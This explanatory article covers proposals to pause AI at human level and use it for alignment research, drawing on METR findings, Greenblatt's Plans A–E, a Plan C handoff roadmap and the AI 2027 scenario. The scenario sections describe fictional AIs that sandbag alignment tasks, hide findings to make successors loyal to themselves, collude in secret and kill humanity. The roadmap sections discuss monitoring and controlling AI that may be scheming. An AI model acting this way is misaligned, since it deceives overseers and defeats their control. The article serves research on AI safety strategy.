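# Deliberately slowing AI development at human level to use AI for alignment research

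## What the proposal is and why it targets human-level AI

Some AI researchers, companies and campaigners want AI developers to deliberately slow down or stop when AI systems can do research about as well as people, before anyone has built systems far better than people. During the slowdown, the human-level systems would work under human supervision on making their successors safe. Supporters disagree about who should slow down, for how long, and what should trigger the slowdown, but they agree that a month of slowdown is more valuable at this point than earlier or later.

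The research is mostly about alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. This is hard because companies train a very large network of numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing that behaviour line by line. Good scores on the company's tests do not show how the system will behave in other situations. The most troubling possibility is scheming, where an AI system hides its real aims from its developers so that it can act on them later, and passes safety tests for as long as doing so serves those aims.

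Human-level AI here means AI that can do most research and office work about as well as skilled people. Writers set the threshold differently. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses two. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists roughly when a company would rather have only its automated researchers than the world's best human team with no AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Superintelligence is a further stage, at which AI is far better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task. The proposal is to lengthen the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence.

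### Why the interval may be short

If nobody intervenes, the interval could last a year or less because of automated AI research, in which AI systems design, train and test the next AI systems. Better systems are better at this research, so they help produce their successors sooner. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks this loop into three links: more capable models supply more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort yields more capable models. Progress keeps accelerating only if the links are strong enough in combination. The second link is doubtful because research also requires computing power for experiments, which extra labour does not supply.

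The best public evidence on the loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave it unusually deep access. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop. A major limitation is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Outsiders can see the conclusion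 and one internal index of capability, but must trust METR for much of the rest.

A doubling may sound modest. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why the speed-up for individual researchers must be much larger. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) The capability of a model depends on the computing power that goes into training it, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, they must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times faster for the product to grow twice as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Suppose the two matter equally, so that

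rate of algorithmic progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments).

If computing power stays the same, going 2 to 3 times faster then takes 4 to 9 times the labour, the square of the speedup. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at the higher pace, so keeping it up takes more labour each month. Cotra roughly guesses 10 times for today, but stresses how uncertain that is. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain at about 12 times.

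Cotra writes that if this compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Lifland and colleagues now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows down, and they put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their record calls for some caution, because less than three months earlier even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration as large as the one they now infer from METR's figures. Davidson is less sure that a runaway will follow and thinks it "could go either way". The doubling at Anthropic shows that labour is useful even without more chips, but a chip shortage could still limit progress later. Even without a runaway, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress 2 to 3 times faster.

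### Why time is worth most at human level

The core argument runs as follows.

1. AI well below human level helps safety research only a little. It can write code and run routine experiments, but people still have to choose the questions and judge the answers, so a pause at this stage buys mostly human-speed work.
2. AI at human level can do whole research projects. A company can run many copies at once, and they work fast. They are also much closer than earlier models to the systems that people will eventually have to make safe, so findings about them are more likely to carry over.
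3. AI far above human level may be impossible to oversee. People might not be able to follow its reasoning, or to tell a sound safety proposal from one with a deliberate flaw. If its aims are wrong by then, its help is worthless and correcting it may be too late.
4. Safety work therefore gains most from time spent between those extremes. Automated AI research would make that stretch unusually short, so this is where developers should slow down.

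*What's the short timeline plan?*, an essay by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sets two minimum conditions for the second step. Developers must protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft, and the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research must not be successfully scheming. In the essay's imagined scenario, developers who meet both conditions use such an AI to do 100 years' worth of human safety research in less than a year, then use the results to make the next system safe enough to trust as well.

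That essay assumes a company unwilling to delay by more than three months. So using AI for alignment research does not depend on a slowdown, and most large AI developers could do it while racing. A slowdown adds more time for the research before the next system arrives, and perhaps a larger part of the company's resources.

### A simple way to count safety work

A rough formula makes it easier to compare the versions of the proposal. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured its inputs well:

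safety work done = length of the interval × research speedup × safety share.

The research speedup is how many times faster research goes with AI help than it would with people alone. The safety share is the fraction of research capacity (people, AI labour and computing power) that goes to safety. The answer comes out in years of work by the company's whole research staff before automation. Here are three cases, each with an interval of six months:

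| Research speedup | Safety share | Calculation | Safety work done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20× | one tenth | 0.5 × 20 × 0.1 | 1 year |
| 20× | six tenths | 0.5 × 20 × 0.6 | 6 years |
| 3× | six tenths | 0.5 × 3 × 0.6 | 0.9 years |

The company has no more time in the second row than in the first. It gets six times as much safety work done just by moving people, AI labour and chips to safety. A company with a tenth of its staff on safety and no AI help would need 60 calendar years to do the same 6 years of work.

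In the third row, people insist on checking what the AI systems produce, which limits all work to three times the old speed. Despite the larger share, the company gets slightly less safety work done than in the first row. A shortage of computing power could have the same effect, so 20× is an optimistic figure for much of the field. If labour and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, 10 times the labour gives only about 3 times the research, and a 20-fold speedup would take 400 times the labour. Theoretical work that needs few experiments would escape this limit, but it would still need checking.

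The formula is crude in other ways. It treats six months at high speed as equal to years at low speed, although some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. It counts sabotaged work from a scheming system the same as honest work. It also treats its inputs as independent, but a company that moves most of its capacity away from building stronger models both raises the safety share and lengthens the interval, because it will reach superintelligence later.

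### How the idea developed

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) includes an early mention of the idea, in a list of reasons for not slowing AI. Grace complained that people who feared extinction from AI had mostly dismissed slowing it, and pointed out that societies often hold back valuable technologies, such as human cloning. One objection Grace had heard was that safety work probably goes best just before someone builds the risky system, so the right strategy might be to get as close to dangerous AI as possible, then stop and do the safety work.

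A few months later, Piper (2023) turned this into a recommendation in *Is it time for a pause?*, a response to an open letter that called for a six-month pause on the largest models. Piper thought it mattered far more to pause later, when the next model "would be powerful enough to obsolete humans entirely". Piper argued that developers should stop at that point and take as long as they need to work on alignment with the help of the models they already have. Piper also wanted AI to slow down in 2023, but valued a pause that year mainly as preparation for the later one.

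Much of the discussion at the time was about saving the ability to slow down for late in AI development, since a developer's lead and the patience of governments and investors are limited. By then, researchers would have better models to study and a clearer view of the danger, and more people would probably be worried enough to accept a delay. An early pause could also make it harder to slow down later. Piper feared that if the letter's pause in practice bound only OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, other companies would catch up and OpenAI would later feel more pressure to push ahead.

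In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out by mid-2027 how to align superintelligence, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, described the plan in the AXRP podcast episode *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The team would train a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then ask it to figure out how to align superintelligence. Today's proposal combines Leike's plan for who would do the research with the idea in Piper's essay about when to stop.

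By June 2026 Anthropic, a leading developer, had adopted some of this language. It wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt the most advanced AI work so that alignment research and society's institutions could keep up. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a personal blog post that quotes the passage, questions how seriously to take it, since a company with billions of dollars coming in would benefit from a pause by its competitors.

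### Where AI stands in late 2026

METR's main yardstick is the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined it as the time people typically take to do tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate, and measured it by timing people with relevant expertise. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with much longer tasks. According to the summary in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that length doubles about every 3.6 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take.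 The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment on AI as a research assistant. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with the older Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment compared two AI models on one task, so it does not measure the full gain over working without AI.

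Models do worse on work without checkable answers. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before. But there are few such tasks, so the trend is hard to project.

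There is also a gap in everyday office work. Faisal reports a calculation by the writer and investor Ramez Naam, based on data OpenAI and Google DeepMind published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the models handled real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart would have given task lengths 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

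Public models match skilled people on much of the research work whose results can be checked, but trail them on work that takes judgment, which is a large part of alignment research. They are not yet human-level AI in the sense used here. But if the forecasts for 2027 are even roughly right, developers and governments have months to decide what to do when human-level AI arrives.

### Five positions

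- One leading company could spend its lead, as in the plans of the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, by using its head start for safety work while rivals catch up.
- The United States and China could agree on a capability ceiling at about the level of top human experts, check that each keeps to it, and raise it in steps.
- Companies or governments could commit in advance to a pause that begins when automated AI research passes a measured trigger.
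- Others want to stop before human level, because, as *pausing ai at human level seems harder than pausing asap* argues, the money to be made by continuing will be enormous by then and AI able to speed up safety work will speed up capabilities too.
- Opponents of slowing down answer that restraint would mostly hold back the careful developers and leave the careless ones, or a rival country, to build superintelligence first.

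## One leading company spends its lead on safety

Having one company spend its lead on safety is the simplest version of the proposal because it needs no treaty. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research first described it as one step on a scale of plans. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project later turned it into a roadmap for the company.

### Plans A to E

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts the possible responses to AI risk by how much political will they need. More political will allows more time for safety work.

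- Plan A needs strong international cooperation. It gives about 10 years, during which AI advances slowly and under control.
- Plan B needs a committed US government, which secures a lead of 1 to 3 years for safety work.
- Plan C needs only a committed company. It spends its own lead of 2 to 9 months and then quickly lets its AI systems take over the work.
- Plan D is for a company that will not slow down. A small team inside it, perhaps ten people, does what it can with limited computing power.
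- Plan E describes a world in which almost nobody is trying. The most useful thing to do there is to build political will.

Greenblatt put the risk that misaligned AI takes control from people at 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. In 2026 Greenblatt raised the figure for Plan A to about 19% and left the figure for Plan D unchanged. Plan A is still much safer than the others, but after weighing the risk under each plan against the chance of ending up in it, Greenblatt concluded that people should work mainly on Plans C and D.

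All of these numbers are personal judgments, because there is no record of past AI takeovers to calculate them from, and well-informed colleagues disagree widely. Eli Lifland, who works with Larsen, made separate estimates for a similar set of plans. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reproduces them, along with the odds that five researchers, including Greenblatt, give each plan of happening. In Lifland's set, Plan B means sabotaging China's AI projects, Plan C+ adds domestic regulation to Plan C, and there is no Plan E.

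| Plan | Odds that it happens (five researchers) | Risk of misaligned takeover (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 3–15% | 28% |
| B: sabotage of China's projects | 8–15% | 50% |
| C+: domestic regulation buys time | 8–25% | 55% |
| C: leading company spends its lead | 10–20% | 60% |
| D: race | 25–50% | 75% |

The weighted risk of takeover is about 61%, using the middle of each range as the plan's likelihood and leaving out futures that fit none of the five plans. The total depends little on which plan is most likely. It is 56% with Plan D at the bottom of its range and the others at the top, and 67% with the reverse.

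The risk column matters much more. Lifland puts the risk under Plan D at 75% and Greenblatt at 45%, although the two worked on the same project. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures but confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. The estimates are for each plan starting in early 2029, but Lifland now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so there may be less time to prepare.

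### What Plan C assumes

Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap for Plan C supplements AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that mainly recommends a deal between the United States and China. They call the roadmap a very rough draft, closer to internal research notes. It sets out what a company should do with limited time, though they expect real companies to behave much less reasonably.

They assume that a responsible company is in the lead and that its leaders will make large sacrifices to prevent takeover, such as slowing down for several months. But these leaders are also competitive. Their instinct is to keep going, and they will accept a large risk of takeover to improve their chances of winning.

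They also assume a lead of 1 to 12 months, a wider range than Greenblatt used in 2025, so an American or foreign rival would overtake the company within that time if it stopped. The same roadmap would suit a US government that was worried enough to regulate its companies as strictly as it could without losing to China, but unwilling to sabotage Chinese projects.

### What a handoff is

Plan C leads up to a handoff, the point at which people let AI systems manage further AI development and safety work. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Greenblatt explains that after a handoff, AI systems would do virtually all the work of building more capable successors and keeping them aligned. They would also make the strategic decisions and deal with outside dangers, such as a rival's misaligned AI or a terrorist with a bioweapon. People would still decide the long-run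 questions of value, such as how the Earth should be governed, and the AI systems would still accept correction from some group of people or human institution.

Before a handoff, the company can treat its AI as untrustworthy, restrict what it can do and check its work. Afterwards the company no longer has these protections, and if the AI turns out to be scheming, the company has probably lost. The handoff can be gradual. For instance, people might trust AI systems with most of the research but still make the strategic choices themselves.

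Greenblatt argues for taking this step because the alternatives would stop working. AI systems no cleverer than top human experts might run more than 30 times faster than people, so a company that waited for human approval of every decision would soon fall behind one that did not. Restrictions and monitoring would also fail at some higher level of capability.

The first AI systems in charge need only be aligned, wise and competent enough to build successors that are more so, which can then do the same. Greenblatt calls this condition the "Basin of Good Deference". Redwood Research suggests aiming for judgment that rivals that of top human experts in safety research and strategy and lasts through the equivalent of decades of work. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists but does not know how hard it is to reach. If the first systems fall outside it, each generation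 could make the problem worse.

Many people object to the whole idea. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) asks whether the AI companies' plans amount to having their AIs take over the world for the right reasons. He thinks most AI companies and their leaders know that a handoff is deeply unwanted but have nothing better to offer. Every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. A company in Plan C cannot make that choice for everyone, because a rival will pass it within a year.

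### The four phases

The first phase, preparation, lasts until AI more than triples the company's research labour or can do virtually the whole job of a fairly senior research engineer as that job stood in early 2025. Until then, AI systems are too weak to threaten humanity directly or to transform safety research.

Anthropic may already be past this point, since Cotra and the company's own staff guess that its gain in labour is 10- to 12-fold. That could be so even if both guesses are much too high, because the threshold is low. By Cotra's square-root formula, tripling labour makes algorithms improve only about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than the speedup Cotra inferred from METR's assessment.

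In the second phase the company keeps building stronger models, but scheming is now plausible and a scheming system could do serious harm. The company therefore has to contain and monitor its AI on the assumption that it might be hostile. Greenblatt and Larsen worry most that such a system would tamper with the training of its successors, which may one day run everything. Their second concern is that it would sabotage safety research, which could trick the company into a handoff to AI that only looks aligned.

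The other change is that AI labour is now very useful for safety, if the company can get good work out of it. That is difficult because much safety research is hard to check, and a system can learn to produce arguments that look valid but are not.

The third phase is the pause, which by default starts when the company has what the roadmap calls "Min-H" (minimum handoff) AI. This is the least capable AI to which a handoff could work if it were also aligned. It has to be able to automate both AI research and continuing technical work on safety. The company then stops increasing its models' general capabilities and spends most of its remaining lead on making them trustworthy.

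During the pause, researchers try to rule out scheming, because a scheming system could pass their other tests on purpose. They also build tests of how the AI behaves on long, open-ended work, and train it until it does well. They keep some tests out of training to see whether the good behaviour carries over to new tasks.

Slow progress towards a safe handoff or signs of scheming are reasons for the company to pause for longer, while a rival close behind is a reason to pause for less time.

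The fourth phase begins with the handoff, after which the AI systems set the overall strategy instead of people inside the company. Greenblatt and Larsen sketch several ways these systems could stop anyone else from building misaligned superintelligence. If alignment turns out to take little extra work, they can give the method to rivals, who will have little reason to refuse it. If it still takes a lot of extra work, rivals in a hurry will not use it, and the systems will have to stay ahead of those rivals, sabotage them, or persuade governments to regulate them. The roadmap includes the possibility that the company takes over the world, so even a handoff to perfectly obedient AI could end very badly for everyone else.

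### Why the default is to stop so late

A company's lead is a fixed number of months. If the company uses them all at the start of the second phase, it will have none left at Min-H, so it should use each month at the point where it allows the most safety work.

The roadmap includes a rough rule for how much that is:

safety speedup = (AI research speedup)^0.6

Both speedups refer to labour. The exponent is below 1 because safety work is more confused than ordinary AI research and harder to check. At the start of the second phase, when the AI research speedup is 3, the safety speedup is 1.9. The safety speedup reaches 5.1 when AI outperforms the best human programmers, which the roadmap puts at an AI research speedup of 15. Between these two points, the roadmap puts the average safety speedup at about 3.

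Larsen gives an 80% range of 5 to 100 times for Min-H and calls it pretty uncertain. The table applies the rule to a company that has a six-month lead, pauses for five months and keeps one month in reserve.

| Where the company stops | AI research speedup | Safety speedup | Safety work done in five months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the second phase | 3× | 1.9× | 10 months |
| AI outdoes the best programmers | 15× | 5.1× | 25 months |
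| Min-H, low end of Larsen's range | 5× | 2.6× | 13 months |
| Min-H, high end of Larsen's range | 100× | 15.8× | 79 months |

The last column shows how long the same safety team would need without AI. At the high end, a month of pause at Min-H is about eight times as productive as one at the start of the second phase. At the low end, it is only about a third more productive, so the case for waiting until Min-H is much weaker. The eightfold figure is probably too high, because the roadmap predicts that safety work will fall further behind at those speeds. But the table holds the safety team constant, and a company that has stopped building stronger models can move many more people and chips to safety.

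Redwood Research argues against waiting even longer for AI beyond Min-H, although such AI would be faster still. It argues that more capable AI is more likely to be scheming, is harder to oversee, and could do more damage if it is misaligned or stolen. It also argues that the extra speed would hardly help, because people limit the pace of the work.

Suppose the company needs three months of human checking, plus AI work that would take people 20 months. AI that is 20 times faster than people does its part in a month, so the total is four months. AI that is 500 times faster does it in a little over a day, which brings the total to just over three months. Once the first AI systems are in charge, they can decide for themselves whether to build something smarter, and can give the question what would be years of human study.

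The argument also holds only if developing AI up to Min-H is fairly safe. Each month the company delays the pause, it trains and uses stronger systems that it does not trust. If the risk of takeover before Min-H is nearly as high as the risk after it, delaying the pause could do more harm than good.

Min-H may also be well above human level in most respects. AI could acquire the necessary judgment last, long after it surpasses people at programming and running experiments. METR's finding that current models are much weaker at work without checkable answers suggests this.

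Greenblatt discusses a related problem with how efficiently AI learns. If a safe handoff requires AI that can learn as much from a few examples as human experts do, that AI could also train on far more data than any person sees in a lifetime, and would quickly become superhuman in most fields. Greenblatt tentatively thinks that less efficient learning is enough for a handoff. If that is wrong, there may be no stage at which AI is ready for a handoff and still roughly at human level.

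One remedy is to train AI specifically for hard conceptual research, so that Min-H arrives earlier relative to other abilities. For example, researchers could test whether a model can rediscover safety ideas that nobody has published. But this is research on making AI more capable, and Greenblatt and Larsen accept that it could speed up the whole race.

### When to stop earlier or go further

Greenblatt and Larsen would change the stopping point in some circumstances, most importantly if control fails. By control they mean containment and monitoring that works even on a hostile AI. They call the most capable AI that a company can still control without too great a burden "Max-C". They expect, though they are not sure, that Max-C is more capable than Min-H. If it is less capable, the company will lose control of its AI before that AI is ready to take over the work, and it could reasonably pause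 while control still holds. They guess that it is usually better to accept some risk of losing control on the way, because that leaves more time to prepare the handoff.

A company with a very long lead can also stop sooner, since it has time for one pause on the way to Min-H and another once it gets there. The paper describes such a lead as unlikely in Plan C.

Poor security can let American companies slow down early while losing almost none of their lead. Suppose they have agreed among themselves to slow down, and China advances mainly by stealing their models and methods. China would then have less to steal and would slow down too. The American companies could match China's pace through most of the remaining development, and might never need a full stop.

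Going beyond Min-H without a handoff can also make sense if smarter AI would speed up the safety work and the company can control it. Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that the work would go faster, because people would still have to understand the results before relying on them. It can also make sense if researchers are confident that their method prevents scheming at higher levels of capability, but have not finished the other preparations.

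Finally, in Plan D the company trains stronger systems whatever its safety team thinks, so the team may do best to wait for the extra help those systems can give.

### Keeping part of the lead

However long the pause lasts, the company should keep some of its lead for afterward. The AI systems that take over the work still have to build successors, and building trustworthy ones takes longer than building the most capable ones. With no lead left, they would have to either cut corners on safety or fall behind a rival that skips the extra work.

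Redwood Research describes the extra work as a tax on top of the effort that goes into capability. The extra work could be negligible if researchers find an alignment method that keeps working as AI improves, or keeping AI trustworthy could take ten times as much effort as making it more capable. The most important measure is how many months of the company's lead this work uses up before the situation is stable.

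Greenblatt guesses that AI systems that start out in good shape have a better than 90% chance of managing with a small or moderate lead, such as one month, but puts a question mark after the 90% and expects that nobody will know how much lead to reserve when the time comes. If the reserve is one month, a company with a one-month lead, the bottom of the roadmap's range, would need its whole lead for the period after the handoff and could not pause at all. A company with a six-month lead could pause for about five months, and one with a year's lead for about eleven.

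The company can also try to lengthen its lead. From the second phase on, Greenblatt and Larsen would use AI labour to develop technology for checking compliance with international agreements, and to build demonstrations that show governments how capable and dangerous the systems are. If governments respond, Plan C could turn into Plan B or even Plan A. Some of their other suggestions, such as weapons research, are obviously dangerous, and misaligned AI could later seize whatever it had helped build.

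### Letting rivals overtake

A company could also permanently end all work on stronger models, put everything into safety and let its rivals pass. Greenblatt and Larsen call this "self immolation". The company could give its findings to whoever eventually carries out the handoff, and governments would have to take its warnings more seriously after such a sacrifice.

The usual reply is that the new leader would probably not use those findings well, so the careful company does more good by keeping its lead. Greenblatt and Larsen think this may be true, but they warn that it is also very convenient for a leading company to believe. They think people may look back on stopping as the obviously right choice, like refusing to take part in an atrocity that others then carried out anyway. They also think a company is quite unlikely to stop, because chief executives will push hard to stay ahead.

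Another way to avoid a handoff is to make people fast enough to stay in charge. The roadmap considers whole brain emulation, running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. Its very low-confidence estimate is that a huge effort using powerful AI might achieve this in 3 to 5 years. That is at least three times the longest lead in Plan C, and Greenblatt and Larsen call the option almost hopeless under that plan.

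### How much the plan would help

Lifland estimates that the time between AI that automates coding and AI that could take over is about 1 year under Plan D and 1.1 years under Plan C, so Plan C adds only about five weeks. Yet Lifland puts the risk of takeover at 75% under Plan D and 60% under Plan C. If both estimates are right, most of the benefit must come from how the company uses its people, AI labour and chips.

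The formula in the previous section shows how that could happen. Lifland's Plan D guarantees only 1% of resources for safety. In *AI 2040*'s story about Plan C, American companies say they can spend 20% of their computing power on safety research and still move faster than China. Going from 1% to 20% multiplies the safety work by 20, while the extra five weeks increase it by only a tenth. A company could make most of that change without pausing, if its leaders were willing.

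Even so, Hamamoto reports that the *AI 2040* team considers Plan C "better than Plan D, but still a bad plan". A few months is too little time for safety teams that are small, rushed and too optimistic about their own work. Greenblatt and Larsen write in the roadmap that misaligned takeover is arguably the most likely outcome. That fits Lifland's 60% estimate better than it fits Greenblatt's own numbers. Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover under Plan D at 45%, and Plan C should be safer, so by those figures a takeover under Plan C is less likely than not.

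Under the roadmap, a company whose researchers catch an AI scheming should tell the public, reconsider how it uses the system and press governments for Plan A. But governments may not be convinced, and a company with a short lead will still have rivals close behind. Greenblatt and Larsen therefore want the company to prepare for the possibility that it will repeatedly catch its AI misbehaving and keep using it.

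A company also has to choose Plan C. The AI Futures Project team does not expect the winner of the race to have a large lead, or to slow down voluntarily to reduce the risk. Greenblatt and Larsen think a typical company will go past Min-H without stopping, while its managers put off any deliberate handoff because it sounds frightening. The AI systems would end up in charge anyway, once people were too slow to follow what was happening.

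## The slowdown in AI 2027 and other 2025 scenarios

Plan C needs a company whose leaders choose to slow down. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how that might happen in a month-by-month story, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Larsen and Lifland are among its five authors. The leading company keeps racing in one of the story's two endings and slows down in the other.

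AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose main rival is DeepCent in China. By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, a model that does AI research better than any person and runs much of the company's daily work, including its cybersecurity. Then signs appear that Agent-4 is scheming. It does better on some alignment tasks when random noise disrupts its internal activity, as if it had been deliberately doing them badly. Probes suggest that this activity often involves the concepts of deception and AI takeover, even during unrelated work. But each sign could have an innocent explanation, and DeepCent is only two months behind.

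In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the New York Times. After a public outcry, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, which votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. The committee votes 6–4 in favor in one ending and 6–4 against in the other.

### The race ending

If the committee votes to continue, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the underlying problem. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, and secretly gives it the goal of protecting Agent-4. By November 2027, Agent-5 is far better at AI research than the best human scientists. China, now three months behind, offers large concessions for a treaty to pause, but the President sees no reason to stop while the US is winning.

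Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to senior officials, and December is probably the last month when people could take back control. An arms race follows. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs propose a peace deal under which both countries replace their AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1. It is meant to serve everyone but serves the two misaligned AIs that designed it. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its expanding factories.

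### How the slowdown works

If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain first locks the memory shared by Agent-4's half a million copies, rather than switching the model off at once. The copies then have to message each other in English, and weaker models can search those messages for lies. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. It had only about ten people with real experience of the problem, so this quintuples its expertise.

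The researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4 from different weeks about its past work, and the copies contradict each other. The researchers discover that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to read the inner workings of neural networks, and had hidden this so that it could make the next model loyal to itself. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in English. OpenBrain does not train it to make that reasoning look good, because that training could teach it to hide its thoughts. These restrictions make Safer-1 less capable than Agent-4, and it speeds up AI research by a factor of 20 rather than 70. It is still misaligned, because its training was otherwise much the same as Agent-4's. But people can read its thoughts, so it cannot plot for long without getting caught.

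The researchers then use Safer-1 to look for a better training method. They try many, read the resulting models' reasoning to see which of the intended principles the models have adopted, and adjust. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest what the new method might include, such as raising the share of computing power that goes to alignment training from 1% to 40%. In January 2028 the researchers produce Safer-2, which is aligned and still readable. Safer-3 follows in February. It has a more powerful design, and people can no longer read its thoughts, but Safer-2 can. The researchers plan to have each model check the next one in this way.

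Meanwhile, OpenBrain has to avoid losing to DeepCent. In November the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government power over private industry, to close the AI projects of the five next-largest American companies. OpenBrain buys most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's total from 20% to 50%.

By December OpenBrain has lost its lead but has five times as much computing power as DeepCent. China fears it will fall behind for good and wants both sides to slow down. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international inspection agency. Engineers on both sides think inspections could work, but neither government trusts them enough or wants to be seen giving in, so the talks fail.

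OpenBrain then uses its chips to regain a small lead. Safer-3 speeds up AI research by a factor of 200, compared with 150 for DeepCent's model. Safer-3 tells the President that the United States could hold back and lose, race to win, or make a deal that would leave more time for caution, and the President chooses to race.

In April 2028, OpenBrain has Safer-4, a superintelligence that Safer-3 designed. In Plan C's terms, the handoff has happened. AIs wrote most of the evidence that Safer-4 is safe, and the human researchers cannot keep up. Some of them beg for more time, but DeepCent is too close behind.

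### How much time it gains

| Date | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | Committee votes to keep using Agent-4 | Committee votes to slow down; Safer-1 replaces Agent-4 |
| November–December 2027 | Agent-5 arrives and gains officials' trust | OpenBrain gets its rivals' chips; talks with China fail |
| January–April 2028 | Agent-5 keeps improving itself | Safer-2 in January, Safer-3 in February, Safer-4 in April |
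| Mid-2028 | Agent-5 is far beyond people in every field | Safer-4 makes a deal with China's AI |
| 2030 | Consensus-1 kills almost everyone | A world government forms under American control |

The slowdown lasts about three months. OpenBrain gives up Agent-4 in October, and in January Safer-2 roughly matches what Agent-4 could do when the slowdown began.

The delay to superintelligence is harder to estimate because the race ending gives no exact date for it. In November 2027 Agent-5 is vastly better than people at AI research and can quickly teach itself to beat experts in other fields. Its closest match in the slowdown ending, Safer-3, arrives three months after Agent-5, and Safer-4 arrives five months after it. A fair estimate of the delay is therefore three to five months. This lengthens the time from Agent-4, in September, to superintelligence from about two months to between five and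 seven.

In AI 2027, the slowdown lasts longer than OpenBrain's two-month lead, leaving none of the reserve that Greenblatt and Larsen later advised keeping. OpenBrain stays competitive because the government gives it other companies' chips.

The time also has to be very productive. Researchers have about two months between Safer-1 and Safer-2. At 20 times the normal speed, that equals a little over three years of research, if safety work speeds up as much as AI research in general, which Greenblatt and Larsen doubt. Yet Kokotajlo and colleagues write that hundreds of top human researchers would need many years to do the same work alone.

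### The deal with China and who ends up in control

DeepCent takes a shortcut on alignment because it cannot risk slowing down, so its next model, DeepCent-2, is misaligned, though the Chinese government trusts it. In July 2028, DeepCent-2 secretly offers Safer-4 to betray China in return for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4 accepts and tells the White House everything, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about a public treaty that looks good for both countries.

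The treaty works as it does in the race ending. The two AIs design Consensus-1, whose first priority is to enforce their bargain, and both countries gradually switch to chips that can run nothing else. This time one of the two AIs serves the humans in charge of it, so people survive and most of them become rich. Around 2030 the AIs help overthrow the Chinese government in a bloodless coup. Other countries join a world government that is called the United Nations but controlled by the United States. A Chinese official who read this ending would have good reason to distrust any treaty that an American AI helped write.

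In the United States, the Oversight Committee holds power. After the mergers it consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. All members must approve any change to the rules the AIs follow. Each member can read the others' conversations with the AIs, which makes it harder for one to plot against the rest. The committee lets both main parties use AI about equally in the 2028 election, and the Vice President wins.

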